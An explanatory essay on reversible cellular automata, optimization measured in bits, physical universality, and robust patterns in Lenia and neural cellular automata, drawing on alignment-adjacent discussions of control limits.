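Many boards can merge at once. Suppose we divide a 999-by-999 square into three-by-three tiles, make the centre cell of each tile either live or dead, and leave every other cell dead. No cell then has more than one live neighbour, so the whole square is empty in the next generation. There are 110,889 tiles, so at least 2^110,889 boards lead to the empty board in a single step.

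A reversible rule takes N different boards to N different boards. If we know only that a board is one of a million, there will still be a million possibilities after any number of generations.

### Building a reversible rule from blocks

In Life, each cell responds to its eight neighbours. Luke Schaeffer notes in *A Physically Universal Cellular Automaton* (2014), the paper that Aaronson's post announced, that no algorithm can decide for every rule of this type whether it is reversible. The Margolus scheme, named after Norman Margolus, avoids the problem by dividing the grid into two-by-two blocks and updating each block as a unit. A block has 16 possible states, so the rule is a table that gives a new state for each. Because each block is updated separately, blocks can affect one another only if the dividing lines move. The lines shift one cell diagonally in the next generation, so that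 every new block takes one cell from each of four old ones, and shift back in the generation after that.

The automaton is reversible exactly when the table has 16 different results. To run it backwards, we look up each result to find the state it came from, and undo the steps in reverse order.

Critters is a rule of this kind:

| Live cells in the block | Number of such states | What happens |
|---|---|---|
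| 0 | 1 | All four cells come alive |
| 1 | 4 | Every cell switches, leaving three live |
| 2 | 6 | Nothing |
| 3 | 4 | Every cell switches, then the block turns by 180 degrees |
| 4 | 1 | All four cells die |

The 16 results are all different, so Critters is reversible. It also has a conservation law. A block with k live cells always ends up with 4 − k, so the number of live cells in each generation equals the number of dead cells in the one before. On a finite board, the number of live cells is therefore the same every second generation.

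In Critters, unlike in Life, a lone live cell lasts forever:

```
Gen. 0     Gen. 1     Gen. 2     Gen. 3     Gen. 4

. . . .    O O O O    . . . .    O O O O    . . . .
. . . .    O O O O    . O . .    O . O O    . . . .
. . O .    O O . O    . . . .    O O O O    . . O .
. . . .    O O O O    . . . .    O O O O    . . . .
```

In generations 0 and 2, the blocks are the four quarters of the picture. In generations 1 and 3, the middle four cells form one block. The background alternates between empty and full, and the one cell that differs from it moves back and forth between two positions.

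In the discussion of Flint's control question, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, mentioned that another way to build a reversible rule is to let each board depend on the previous two. For example, a cell's next state could be the one Life's rule gives, flipped if the cell was live one generation ago. Any two successive boards then determine both the next board and the one before them.

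### Measuring optimization in bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky turned his idea of optimization as hitting a small target into a number. We count the outcomes that an agent would like at least as much as the one it got, divide by the number of all possible outcomes, and take the logarithm:

bits of optimization = log₂(all outcomes / outcomes at least as good)

An outcome in the best millionth scores 19.9 bits, and one in the best trillionth scores 39.9.

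Entropy uses the same scale. If N boards are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ N, the number of yes-or-no answers needed to identify the board. A process that turns a million equally likely boards into one board lowers the entropy by 19.9 bits. Alex Altair, who corrected Krakovna and Kumar's eater example, wrote *Introduction to abstract entropy* (2022) because his research on optimization convinced him he needed to understand entropy.

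The score depends on what we think would have happened anyway. Suppose someone wants an empty 100-by-100 square in Life and gets it. If all 2^10,000 possible fillings of the square are equally likely, the result scores 10,000 bits, because only one of them is empty. But Life's rule would have turned a random filling into ash on its own. With about one object in every 13-by-13 area, the square would contain about 59 objects. If objects were scattered independently, the square would be empty by chance about once in e^59 cases, so clearing it scores only about 85 bits.

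The second figure better measures what a clearing machine contributes. Yudkowsky says the probabilities should describe the world without optimization, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* likewise compares outcomes with a default, such as what we would expect if we did nothing.

A high score is not always evidence of an optimizer, either. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagined knowing in advance that any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result would then be evidence against an optimizer, even though chance produces a result that good only once in 1,024 tries.

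### What a reversible rule forbids

Under a reversible rule, a still life's only predecessor is itself. A glider therefore cannot vanish into one, so nothing like the eater can exist. A block also could not regrow a missing cell without leaving some trace of the damage elsewhere.

The limit is much stricter for Flint's control question. Christiano commented that reversibility makes the task impossible on average, and counting the possible boards shows why. Flint's board has 10^60 cells, of which the designer sets 10^40. Suppose the rule is reversible and each cell has two states. The random cells can start in 2^(10^60 − 10^40) ways, each of which must lead to a different final board. If the designer's pattern always brought C cells to the same chosen states, the final boards could differ only in the remaining cells, which have 2^(10^60 − C) possible arrangements. So C can be at most 10^40.

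The pattern can therefore bring no more cells under control than the designer set at the start. If it had to succeed on only 1 per cent of the fillings, the limit would rise by just six cells. Even if a tenth of the cells in the picture could be wrong, the pattern could succeed on no more than about one filling in 2^(0.53 × 10^60).

Christiano added that a controller might succeed if the environment were special in some way, for example if it were sparse. Sparseness would not be enough in Critters, because over two generations the rule permutes the set of boards with a given number of live cells. If all those boards are equally likely at the start, they are still equally likely a million generations later, however few live cells they have. The designer's corner adds some order, but no more than its cells can hold.

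A controller needs an uneven starting state, such as a crowded area next to a large empty one. Janzing (2010), in *Is there a physically universal cellular automaton or Hamiltonian?*, proposes a starting state in which half the cells are random and the other half are blank. He compares this to the boundary between a hot and a cold reservoir, and says that life requires such an imbalance. The controller can then clear part of the crowded area by moving disorder into the empty one.

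### Optimization that does not last

On a finite board, a reversible rule must eventually return to the starting state. The board has only finitely many states, so one must repeat, and the first to repeat must be the starting state, because any other would have two predecessors. In the comments on *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research*, this led to the claim that long-term optimization is impossible in such a world, because the world visits every state in its cycle equally often.

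One reader objected that an optimizer can choose a loop it likes by choosing where to start. A designer could pick a loop on which most boards have some desired property. But a history that starts on a board without the property cannot gain it permanently, because the loop returns to that board. In Krakovna and Kumar's terms, the pattern could achieve the property but never fix it.

This matters less than it may seem, because a board the size of Flint's has 2^(10^60) states, so a loop can be far longer than the 10^60 generations he allows. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* similarly suggests that optimization may be a temporary feature of a system's history, since many physical systems eventually spread out over all the states they can reach.

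On an infinite board, the history doesn't have to loop, because the traces of what happened can move away forever. In a reversible automaton, two spaceships that approach from far away and collide can't leave only a fixed pattern behind. *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research* points out that something must eventually leave the area, because otherwise a large enough finite board around the collision would never return to its starting state. In Life, two colliding gliders can leave nothing behind.

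### Waste heat and fuel

The second law of thermodynamics has the same effect in our universe. The total entropy of an isolated system does not fall, so anyone who puts one part in order has to make another part more disordered.

Yudkowsky gives the example of a switch that might be at 0 or 1. Someone who wants it at 1, whatever its present position, has to merge two possibilities into one. The lost bit must go elsewhere, perhaps into a single photon of waste heat. This still counts as optimization because the person cares about the switch, not the photon. If people cared about every detail of the world equally, the second law would prevent them from improving anything.

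Landauer's principle, which the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961, puts a price on the switch. Erasing one bit of information at absolute temperature T releases at least

k T ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. The principle is a consequence of reversibility. Since the laws of physics cannot merge the two possible states of the switch, the difference between them has to survive in the surroundings. In Life, an eater can erase gliders without any such cost.

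A commenter called Ben explained that an AI trying to rearrange our universe would therefore need fuel, meaning something orderly that it could scramble without spoiling the result. It could find fuel along the way, but would usually have to choose whether to use each thing it found as fuel or as part of what it was arranging, because it could not do both.

### Does irreversibility make ash easier to clear?

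JenniferRM, the commenter who had tried to clear ash with glider guns, expected that no stream of gliders could clear every kind of ash, but that a stream designed with detailed information about the ash might succeed. She thought there might be a result relating the amount of information to the amount of ash, like the one for Maxwell's demon. Maxwell's demon is an imaginary creature that seems to break the second law of thermodynamics by sorting molecules, but gathering and erasing the information it uses produces enough entropy to offset the reduction. Altair replied that entropy in Life can fall everywhere at once, which he considered a pretty good reason to think an ash-clearing machine is possible.

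He is right that no law like the second law of thermodynamics forbids such a machine. Even without one, Life's rule destroys a great deal of information. A random board with half its cells live has one bit of entropy per cell, while a board with the density of settled ash can have at most about 0.19 bits per cell, so more than four fifths of the original entropy is lost.

But ash is the debris left after this merging has stopped. A board of still lifes doesn't change from one step to the next, so two different boards of still lifes stay different until something disturbs them. It is difficult to disturb them without making more debris. Altair's argument removes one reason to think that clearing is impossible, but the case that it is possible still rests on the trials.

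Irreversibility also makes the machine harder to protect. If a stray glider and one of the machine's own gliders destroy each other, no trace of the machine's glider remains, so the machine can restore it only from a spare copy.

A controller that can observe the ash may not need to observe much. A theorem by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd, the subject of a December 2025 post listed under LessWrong's *Entropy* tag, limits how much observation can help. A controller that observes a system can lower the system's entropy further than the best blind controller can, but by at most as many bits as it has learned. Under Life's rule, a blind controller can sometimes achieve the whole reduction, as Callahan's method for sparse blocks shows. We therefore can't use the theorem to work out in advance how much a machine would have to sense in ordinary ash.

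### Should a model world be reversible?

*Consider using reversible automata for alignment research* lists several ways in which Life is unlike our world: Life has no obvious conservation laws, objects often disappear, and most collisions destroy both objects. It suggests that a reversible rule would remove most of these differences, making results about agents more likely to apply to our universe. Christiano also favoured a simple, reversible rule with conservation laws.

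Cunningham had suggested Critters for this purpose, but saw two disadvantages. Its rule is more complicated than Life's, so it is a less striking example of complexity from simple rules, and self-replication would be harder to demonstrate.

Life is useful for testing a definition of optimization, which should work under any rule, but it is poorly suited to studying the resources that control requires, because erasing information in Life requires none. Even if the answer to Flint's question is yes in Life, we would learn little about a reversible universe, where the same task is impossible if the surroundings are completely random.

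Reversibility may not be the only feature of physics worth copying. Margolus, commenting on Aaronson's post, suggested that robust evolution may require a form of special relativity, because complex structures have to be able to move without disrupting their internal workings. In Life we can't simply take a computer and make it move. Critters doesn't solve this, and commenters on *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research* doubted that any automaton on a grid could fully satisfy relativity.

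### Physical universality

Janzing wanted a model of physics in which the controller is the same kind of thing as the system it controls, so that we can choose where to draw the boundary between them. In such a model, a laser, the computer that runs it and the ions it manipulates are all parts of one system, and the experiment is a particular starting state of that system. He describes his paper as mainly a list of open problems.

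An automaton is physically universal if, for every finite region R and every transformation f of its contents, there is some setting e of all the cells outside R, and some time t, such that

(state of R after t generations) = f(c) for every possible starting content c

The same e has to work for every c, because the designer doesn't know what R contains. Janzing considered requiring only that the outside could bring R to any chosen state, but that would be too easy to meet. Under a rule that shifts every cell one place to the right, a designer can put the desired pattern a suitable distance to the left and wait. The same rule could never rotate whatever pattern R contained, or switch all its cells.

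Life is not physically universal, because some of what R contains can vanish before anything outside can reach it. Reversibility is necessary for physical universality but not sufficient. Margolus designed a reversible automaton that imitates colliding billiard balls and can carry out computations, but Schaeffer points out that it also permits walls that nothing can cross or destroy, so no machine outside a walled box could find out what the box contained.

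### Schaeffer's automaton

Schaeffer built the first automaton proved to be physically universal. It uses the Margolus scheme and treats live cells as particles. In each block, diagonally opposite cells swap contents unless the block has exactly three particles. A lone particle therefore moves diagonally forever, two particles pass through each other, and particles collide only when exactly three are in the same block. The number of particles never changes.

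To transform a square 2n cells on a side, the designer places particles outside it so that the following happens:

1. The contents of the square leave by themselves. Within 2n generations the square is empty, and everything that was in it is moving away in four groups, one in each diagonal direction.
2. The designer's particles meet the four groups and steer them into a single column. The gaps carry information too, so they have to be kept in order along with the particles.
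3. Further collisions act as logic gates. The resulting circuit runs the rule backwards to work out what the square contained, applies the transformation, and runs the rule backwards again to find which four groups would produce the result.
4. More collisions create those four groups and send them back to the square, where they meet and form the new contents.

In general, the new contents last for only one generation. Schaeffer explained in a comment that this is unavoidable, because the requested pattern may be one that changes in the next generation. Soon afterwards, the machine breaks up into particles that fly apart. Aaronson noted that a second layer of machinery could catch the particles and rebuild the first layer, and a third could rebuild the second.

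Salo and Törmä built a version with a single row of cells in *A One-Dimensional Physically Universal Cellular Automaton* (2015). In *Does universal controllability of physical systems prohibit thermodynamic cycles?* (2018), Janzing and Wocjan used such automata to study the thermodynamic cost of computation and control. The problem, which Janzing had raised in 2010, is that a controller that returns a system to its original state may itself end up changed, so a second controller has to reset the first, and so on without end.

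Aaronson values physical universality because a computationally universal machine may still be unable to do much to its surroundings. He jokes about a universe of eggheads who can search for mathematical counterexamples but can't build a shelter. Rendell's Turing machine in Life has much the same limitation.

### Control from outside and control from a corner

Physical universality may sound like a positive answer to Flint's question, but the two problems are nearly opposites.

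| | Janzing | Flint |
|---|---|---|
| What the designer sets | Every cell outside the target | One part in 10^20 of the board |
| What the designer doesn't know | The contents of a finite region | Nearly the whole board |
| Required result | Any transformation, carried out exactly | Something close to one simple picture |
| Must work for | Every possible content | 99 per cent of fillings |

The limit on reversible control explains why Janzing's task can be possible even though Flint's is not. Schaeffer's machine has unlimited surroundings in a known state, so it always has room for whatever it removes from the square. A pattern in Flint's corner would run out of room after clearing an area as large as the corner.

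Schaeffer's machine also needs surroundings free of stray particles, because a single one could spoil a collision. Aaronson calls it wildly sensitive to the smallest amount of noise. Schaeffer thought a more tolerant version might be possible, but that no machine could correct one kind of error. If something changes a cell inside the square before the machine reads it, the altered contents are exactly what different starting contents would have produced, so no machine can detect the change.

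### Copying under a reversible rule

Physical universality includes the ability to copy. A commenter on Aaronson's post observed that Schaeffer's automaton could make any number of copies of a region, but each would last only one generation. Schaeffer says that the ability to construct any pattern does not imply that self-reproducing machines exist.

In *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) constructed an automaton that can simulate any Turing machine but cannot sustain non-trivial self-replication. This challenges the natural assumption, dating back to John von Neumann's work in the 1940s, that any physical system capable of universal computation can also support self-replicating objects.

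Under a reversible rule, a replicator also can't erase all trace of whatever occupies the space for its copy, as it could in principle in Life. It has to move that information elsewhere, and if the rule conserves live cells, it has to find enough of them to build with. Cunningham therefore expected any replicator in Critters to need a source of food.

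## Lenia and neural cellular automata: patterns that recover

Some researchers have changed Life's rule to get sturdier patterns than Life's fragile blocks and machines. Under some of the newer rules, moving patterns survive repeated collisions with obstacles, and a picture of a lizard grows back after someone erases part of it. Each cell still responds only to nearby cells. But the researchers chose these rules because they produce such results, so it is unclear how much of the recovery is due to the pattern rather than the rule.

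### Replacing on and off with continuous values

Bert Wang-Chak Chan introduced Lenia, a family of continuous automata, in *Lenia* (2018). A Lenia cell can have any value from 0 to 1. At each step it takes a weighted average, u, of the values in a disc around it. A growth function G turns this average into a number between −1 and 1, and the cell adds a small fraction of that number to its value:

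A(x, t + Δt) = A(x, t) + Δt × G(u), cut off at 0 and 1

G(u) = 2 exp(−(u − μ)² / (2σ²)) − 1

A(x, t) is the value of cell x at time t, and Δt is the length of a time step. A cell grows fastest when its average is exactly μ, and σ determines how far the average can be from μ before the cell shrinks.

Lenia's counterpart to the glider is a pattern called Orbium. *Discretization-Dependent Dissolution of (Dis)Continuous Gliders* (2024) gives its values as μ = 0.15 and σ = 0.015, so a cell grows only if its average is between about 0.132 and 0.168. The weights form a ring, so cells halfway between the centre and the edge of the disc count most. With a time step of 0.1, a cell at 0.4 rises to 0.46 if its average is 0.16, and falls to 0.3 if its average is 0.2.

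Life is a special case of Lenia. Each of the eight neighbours has weight 1, the cell itself has weight ½, and the total is divided by 8.5. G is 1 if this average is between 0.28 and 0.42, and −1 otherwise. A dead cell with three live neighbours has an average of 3/8.5, or 0.35. A live cell has an average of 0.29 with two live neighbours and 0.41 with three. Every other combination falls outside the range. With a time step of 1, the cell goes straight to 0 or 1, as in Life.

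Chan later extended Lenia in *Lenia and Expanded Universe* (2020), so that a board can have several layers, called channels, and several rules whose effects add up. These additions give researchers many more choices to make. A small version with three rules, in *Complex System Exploration with Interactive Human Guidance* (2025), has 41 numbers to set.

### Matter that cannot vanish

Under most settings, the matter in Lenia either dies out or spreads across the whole board. Plantec, Hamon and colleagues (2022), in *Flow-Lenia*, prevented both by keeping the total amount of matter constant. They used Lenia's weighted averages to set how attractive each place is, instead of how much each cell grows. Matter flows towards the more attractive places, but also spreads out where too much has collected. Each cell sends its contents to nearby cells according to this flow, so whatever leaves one cell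 arrives in another. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) explains that a cell can hold any amount of matter, rather than at most 1.

A pattern in Flow-Lenia can still break up or thin out, but it can grow only by taking matter from elsewhere. *Flow-Lenia* (2025), the longer account, describes boards with food that patterns can consume to gain mass.

In Flow-Lenia, the rule's parameters can also move with the matter, so two patterns on one board can follow different local rules, and the rules can mix where their matter meets. Plantec and colleagues ran large boards with many such "species" and traced how they descended from one another.

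### Searching for patterns that survive obstacles

Orbium can die when it hits an obstacle or another Orbium. Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search*, looked for sturdier moving patterns. They put disc-shaped obstacles in a separate channel and wrote a rule that removes any matter touching one. A pattern can therefore detect an obstacle only by losing part of itself. Their search could adjust 130 numbers in the rest of the rule and all 1,600 cells of a starting square.

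Their main tool was gradient descent. A program ran the automaton for 50 steps and compared the final board with one that had a disc of matter at a chosen position. It then worked backwards through the steps to find which small changes to the rule and the starting square would reduce the difference. This works because Lenia's values can change smoothly, whereas a cell in Life is either live or dead and so provides no gradient.

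Gradient descent does badly by itself here. If the pattern ends up nowhere near the disc, small changes make no difference to the score. A moving pattern must also grow at the front as fast as it dies at the back, and a slight change to the rule can upset this balance. Hamon and colleagues therefore combined gradient descent with diversity search, which collects many different results and uses them as starting points. After filling a library with 40 random settings, the program repeated four steps 120 times:

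1. It picked a new target position, usually a little further than any pattern had reached.
2. It took from the library the settings that had come closest to that position, and usually made some random changes to them.
3. It improved them by gradient descent, with eight obstacles in new random places each time.
4. It tested the result on 20 arrangements of obstacles and added it to the library.

The left half of the board had no obstacles, so the search first produced patterns that could move and later ones that could cope with collisions. Hamon and colleagues traced one run and found that the furthest-travelling pattern came from a roundabout series of earlier results. The search did much worse when they replaced gradient descent with random changes. Without obstacles, it produced faster patterns that survived fewer collisions, even compared with patterns of similar speed from the search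 with obstacles.

### What the patterns survived

The main test placed 24 obstacles on the board, one of them directly in the pattern's path, and ran 50 times for 2,000 steps each time. A pattern counted as surviving if its matter stayed in one piece and neither died out nor grew too much. This is looser than Beer's criterion for a glider, because a pattern that turned into something else of similar size would pass.

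Ten runs of the search produced 1,600 settings, of which 486 gave moving patterns. Of these patterns, 261 were robust, surviving more than 95 per cent of the time. A random search with the same number of simulations, about 117,000, found only 30 moving patterns, 20 of them robust. Success varied widely between runs of the original search, with two runs producing 183 of the 261 robust patterns and one producing none.

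So the search was far better at finding patterns that move, but its patterns were no more likely to survive stationary obstacles than the few found at random. But they were much faster, and a fast pattern meets more obstacles in 2,000 steps. Hamon and colleagues then took the ten best patterns from each method and the ten best from Chan's collection, and tested them against disturbances that the search had not included. The table gives the average survival rates.

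| Disturbance | From the search | From random settings | From Chan's collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 still obstacles | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Obstacles moving one cell per step | 97% | 42% | 2% |
| Obstacles moving two cells per step | 71% | 13% | 0% |
| Obstacles moving three cells per step | 32% | 7% | 0% |
| Each cell updates in only a fifth of steps, at random | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Strong noise in every update | 32% | 44% | 70% |
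| Very strong noise in the starting square | 94% | 79% | 32% |
| Pattern shrunk to 15% of its size | 90% | 30% | 0% |

The clearest gain was in surviving moving obstacles, which the search had never used. But the patterns from Chan's collection withstood noise in every update much better than those found by the search, so robustness to collisions does not necessarily carry over to other disturbances.

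When Hamon and colleagues erased part of one of the patterns by hand, it regrew and set off in a different direction. Some patterns kept their shape after colliding with a copy of themselves, and some collisions produced a third copy. They use the term "sensorimotor agent" for a moving pattern that survives more than 95 per cent of the obstacle runs. Hamon and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their analysis are subjective and that later work should use a more formal definition of agency.

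Since then, researchers have automated more of this kind of search. In *Automating the Search for Artificial Life With Foundation Models*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2025) used AI models trained on images and text to look for lifelike simulations. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* applied diversity search to whole ecosystems instead of single patterns.

### Training a rule to grow a lizard

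To make a neural cellular automaton, a designer chooses a picture, and a program finds a rule that grows it. *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method. Its best-known example is a small green lizard that grows from a single live cell.

Each cell holds 16 numbers. Four give its colour and transparency, and the other 12 are hidden values that cells use to store information and pass it to their neighbours. A small neural network, the same in every cell, uses the cell's numbers and those of its neighbours to calculate how the cell should change. Quanta Magazine's *Self-Assembly Gets Automated in Reverse of ‘Game of Life’* (2025) puts the network's size at about 8,000 adjustable numbers. A network that reproduced Life's rule would need only 25. Cells update at random intervals, so they cannot rely on a shared clock.

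To train the network, the program lets the pattern grow from one cell, compares it with the lizard, and uses gradient descent to adjust the network. Mordvintsev and colleagues did this in three ways:

- **Growing.** They trained the network only to reach the picture. If the automaton then kept running, some patterns exploded and others decayed, while a few were almost stable or even regrew missing parts.
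- **Persisting.** They trained it to hold the picture for a long time. These patterns often regrew some damage, although nobody had trained them to.
- **Regenerating.** They damaged the pattern during training and adjusted the network until the lizard came back. These patterns recovered much better, especially from damage near the centre.

Training a pattern to resist damage can have odd side effects. Mordvintsev told Quanta Magazine that when he trained one pattern to protect its eyes, it grew a third eye as a spare.

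Noise may also explain some of the recovery. In 2024 Ben Hartl, Sebastian Risi and Michael Levin gave an automaton two ways to produce a picture. It could store the picture pixel by pixel in a memory, or its network could learn to draw it. Quanta Magazine reports that the automaton relied on the memory when conditions were perfect and on the network when the researchers added noise. The networks trained with noise also learned a new picture faster, because they could reuse skills such as drawing lines.

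Recovery still depends on the training. *High-Res Neural Cellular Automata*, presented by esychology in June 2026, describes neural automata that grow detailed pictures and repair them when a user damages them. One user wiped out a picture of a kitten with five brush strokes. esychology replied that the automaton both makes and maintains the picture, and attributed the failure to something missing from its training.

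### A few cells that redirect the rest

In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata*, Randazzo, Mordvintsev and colleagues (2021) tried a subtler kind of interference than erasing cells. They replaced some cells with adversarial cells that ran a different network, trained to mislead the others. The original cells kept their own network, so the adversarial cells could affect them only through the values they passed to their neighbours.

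Their first target was an automaton from *Self-classifying MNIST Digits* (2020), whose cells form a handwritten digit and have to agree on which digit it is. Randazzo and colleagues trained intruder cells to make all the cells classify the digit as an eight. The intruders made up a tenth of the cells during training, but one cell in a hundred was often enough. Most digits returned to the correct classification once the intruders were gone, so the intruders had to stay to maintain the error.

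The lizard was much harder to control. When intruders trained to remove its tail replaced a tenth of the cells, they sometimes succeeded, sometimes only shortened the tail, and sometimes made the whole pattern unstable. Intruders trained to turn the lizard red failed completely at that proportion. They succeeded when they replaced 60 per cent of the cells, but the change did not last.

Randazzo and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the two automata's tasks. The digit can change at any time, so its cells must be able to change their output when information arrives from distant cells. The lizard's cells only had to produce a lizard. This fits Krakovna and Kumar's suspicion that it is hard for a pattern to be both robust and retargetable.

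A gentler change to every cell worked better. At each step, Randazzo and colleagues multiplied the 16 numbers in every live cell by a fixed 16-by-16 matrix, which they had trained to remove the tail. A weaker version of the change left part of the tail, and a reversed version made the tail longer. The tail grew back when they stopped applying the change, and they found no change of this kind with a lasting effect, so the lizard's target stayed the same throughout.

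### Back to discrete cells

In *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata* (2025), Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues trained automata whose cells hold only zeros and ones, as Life's do. They replaced the neural network with a circuit of logic gates, each of which performs one of 16 operations, such as AND or OR, on two inputs.

Gradient descent cannot work on just zeros and ones, so during training the gates use values between 0 and 1. For example, AND becomes a × b, and OR becomes a + b − a × b. These formulas give the usual answers when a and b are 0 or 1, and change smoothly in between. Each gate starts as a mixture of all 16 operations and gradually favours one. After training, the program keeps only the most likely operation for each gate, leaving an ordinary digital circuit.

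As a first test, Miotti and colleagues trained a circuit on all 512 arrangements of a three-by-three square in Life. It learned the rule perfectly, and gliders and blocks behaved as usual. The circuit used 336 gates, although the rule can be stated in two sentences, so a learned circuit is not necessarily easy to read.

They then trained a circuit to turn random cells, each with eight bits, into a checkerboard in 20 steps. After they removed the gates that did nothing useful, the circuit had only five left. It also worked on a board four times larger. When they disabled a large block of cells, the rest of the checkerboard still formed, and when they switched the cells back on, the missing part filled in.

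Miotti and colleagues had not trained the circuit to repair damage, but they had trained it to make a checkerboard, starting every run from random cells. Repairing a damaged checkerboard is a milder version of the same problem.

A lizard outline on a 20-by-20 board took 128 bits per cell and 577 gates. Miotti and colleagues report that training is often unstable and needs a lot of tuning, which makes larger patterns difficult. *A Framework Based on Graph Cellular Automata for Similarity Evaluation* (2025) adapts the gates to study street networks. It notes that the original version suits only regular grids and makes basic arithmetic hard to express.

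The checkerboard can recover from extensive damage even though its cells are discrete and respond only to their neighbours. So neither feature is enough to explain why machines in Life are so fragile.

### How much of the recovery belongs to the rule?

Conway chose Life's rule before anyone knew what an eater could do. The block and the eater both follow that rule, so any difference in what they survive must come from how their cells are arranged. In a neural cellular automaton, by contrast, the designer trains the rule to restore one particular pattern, such as a lizard. The instructions for regrowing the lizard's tail are in the network that runs in every cell of the board, so a sceptic could say that the rule restores the lizard and the pattern contributes very little.

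We can test how much a pattern contributes to its own recovery by keeping the rule and changing the pattern. In the lizard automaton, a single live cell grows into a complete lizard, so almost all of the adult pattern is unnecessary for recovery. The rule is mostly responsible, although the pattern contributes something, since nothing grows back if every live cell is erased. In Life, by contrast, few arrangements of seven cells can eat a glider and return to their original form, so recovery depends more on the pattern.

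Lenia is a less clear case. The search rewarded patterns for being compact and in the right place and left their detailed form open, but it chose the rule and the starting square together. When Hamon and colleagues replaced the starting square with a plain disc, brighter on one side, it grew into the same moving pattern. A much larger disc split into several patterns. They conclude that the learned rules tend to encode a particular form. However, many smaller or evenly shaded discs died, so the starting pattern still matters. Each pattern in the table also has its own rule, so the survival rates show which combinations of rule and pattern do well, but can't separate the effect of the rule from that of the pattern.

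One reply is that living things depend on physics too. A salamander can regrow a leg only because chemistry works as it does, yet we say that the salamander regrew it. The network may also be more like a genome than a law of physics, since nearly every cell in a salamander carries the same genome. Hartl, Risi and Levin make a similar comparison, in which a genome specifies a process that produces an organism's shape rather than describing the shape directly. If the network is the lizard's genome, we can credit the lizard with the recovery.

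This reply is right that a pattern can deserve credit for recovering even if it depends on the rule. But a salamander's genome is made of molecules inside the salamander, where radiation or a virus can damage it. The laws of physics that govern the salamander are the same for frogs and rocks, and are not adjusted to suit any of them. The lizard's network is in every cell, blank or live, and nothing that happens on the board can alter it. AIXI's policy is protected in the same way, unlike an embedded agent's. Ken Stanley, who studies evolution in nature and in computers, told Quanta Magazine of another difference, which is that natural evolution has no target shape to work towards.

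The checkerboard could in principle be built inside Life, as a grid of metacells large enough to run the five-gate circuit. If one metacell were in the wrong state, its neighbours would correct it. But the grid would still be as fragile as any other machine in Life. If a stray glider broke the machinery inside a metacell, the circuit could not repair the damage, because it specifies only how to make a checkerboard, not how to build a metacell.

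Some newer systems move part of the rule onto the board. In Flow-Lenia, a pattern's matter carries the parameters of its own rule, and contact with another pattern can change them. *Petri Dish NCA* (Zhang, Risi and Darlow, 2025) puts several neural automata on one board, where they compete for space and keep learning while the simulation runs. Patterns on the same board can differ in their rules as well as their shapes, so an experimenter can compare them much as we compare species. But the matter is still moved, or the networks trained, by a fixed procedure that the patterns cannot damage.

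### Which systems can we analyse exactly?

Beer tried all 16,777,216 arrangements of the cells around a glider. Hamon and colleagues used his idea of a cognitive domain to design their tests, but say that listing every possible disturbance is not feasible in Lenia, so they tested a sample. Even if a pattern survives all 50 runs of the main test, its true failure rate could be nearly 6 per cent. That is a good result for an experiment, but Flint's control question requires failure rates below one in 10^55.

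Computers can run Life exactly, but they can only approximate a continuous rule, using a grid and short time steps. *Discretization-Dependent Dissolution of (Dis)Continuous Gliders* examines moving patterns that survive or dissolve depending on the approximation. A pattern that looks robust may therefore survive only because of the size of the grid squares or the time step.

Mathematicians can study the continuous equations directly if the growth function is bounded and has no sudden jumps, as *Existence of Life in Lenia* (2022) assumes. Lenia's smooth growth function meets these conditions, but the one that reproduces Life does not. The cut-off at 0 and 1 also complicates the analysis. *Non-Platonic Autopoiesis of a Cellular Automaton Glider in Asymptotic Lenia* (2024) studies a variant that needs no cut-off, because each cell moves only part of the way towards a target value between 0 and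 1.

Neural automata are harder still to analyse, because each cell has 16 continuous values and the rule has thousands of adjustable numbers. Logic-gate automata are more promising. The checkerboard circuit has five gates with two inputs each, so it can depend on at most ten of the 72 bits in a neighbourhood of nine eight-bit cells. A table with at most 1,024 rows, rather than 2^72, would therefore describe everything the circuit does, and someone could study it much as Beer studied the glider. The lizard circuit is also finite, but it has 577 gates, so a complete table would probably be impossible to write out.
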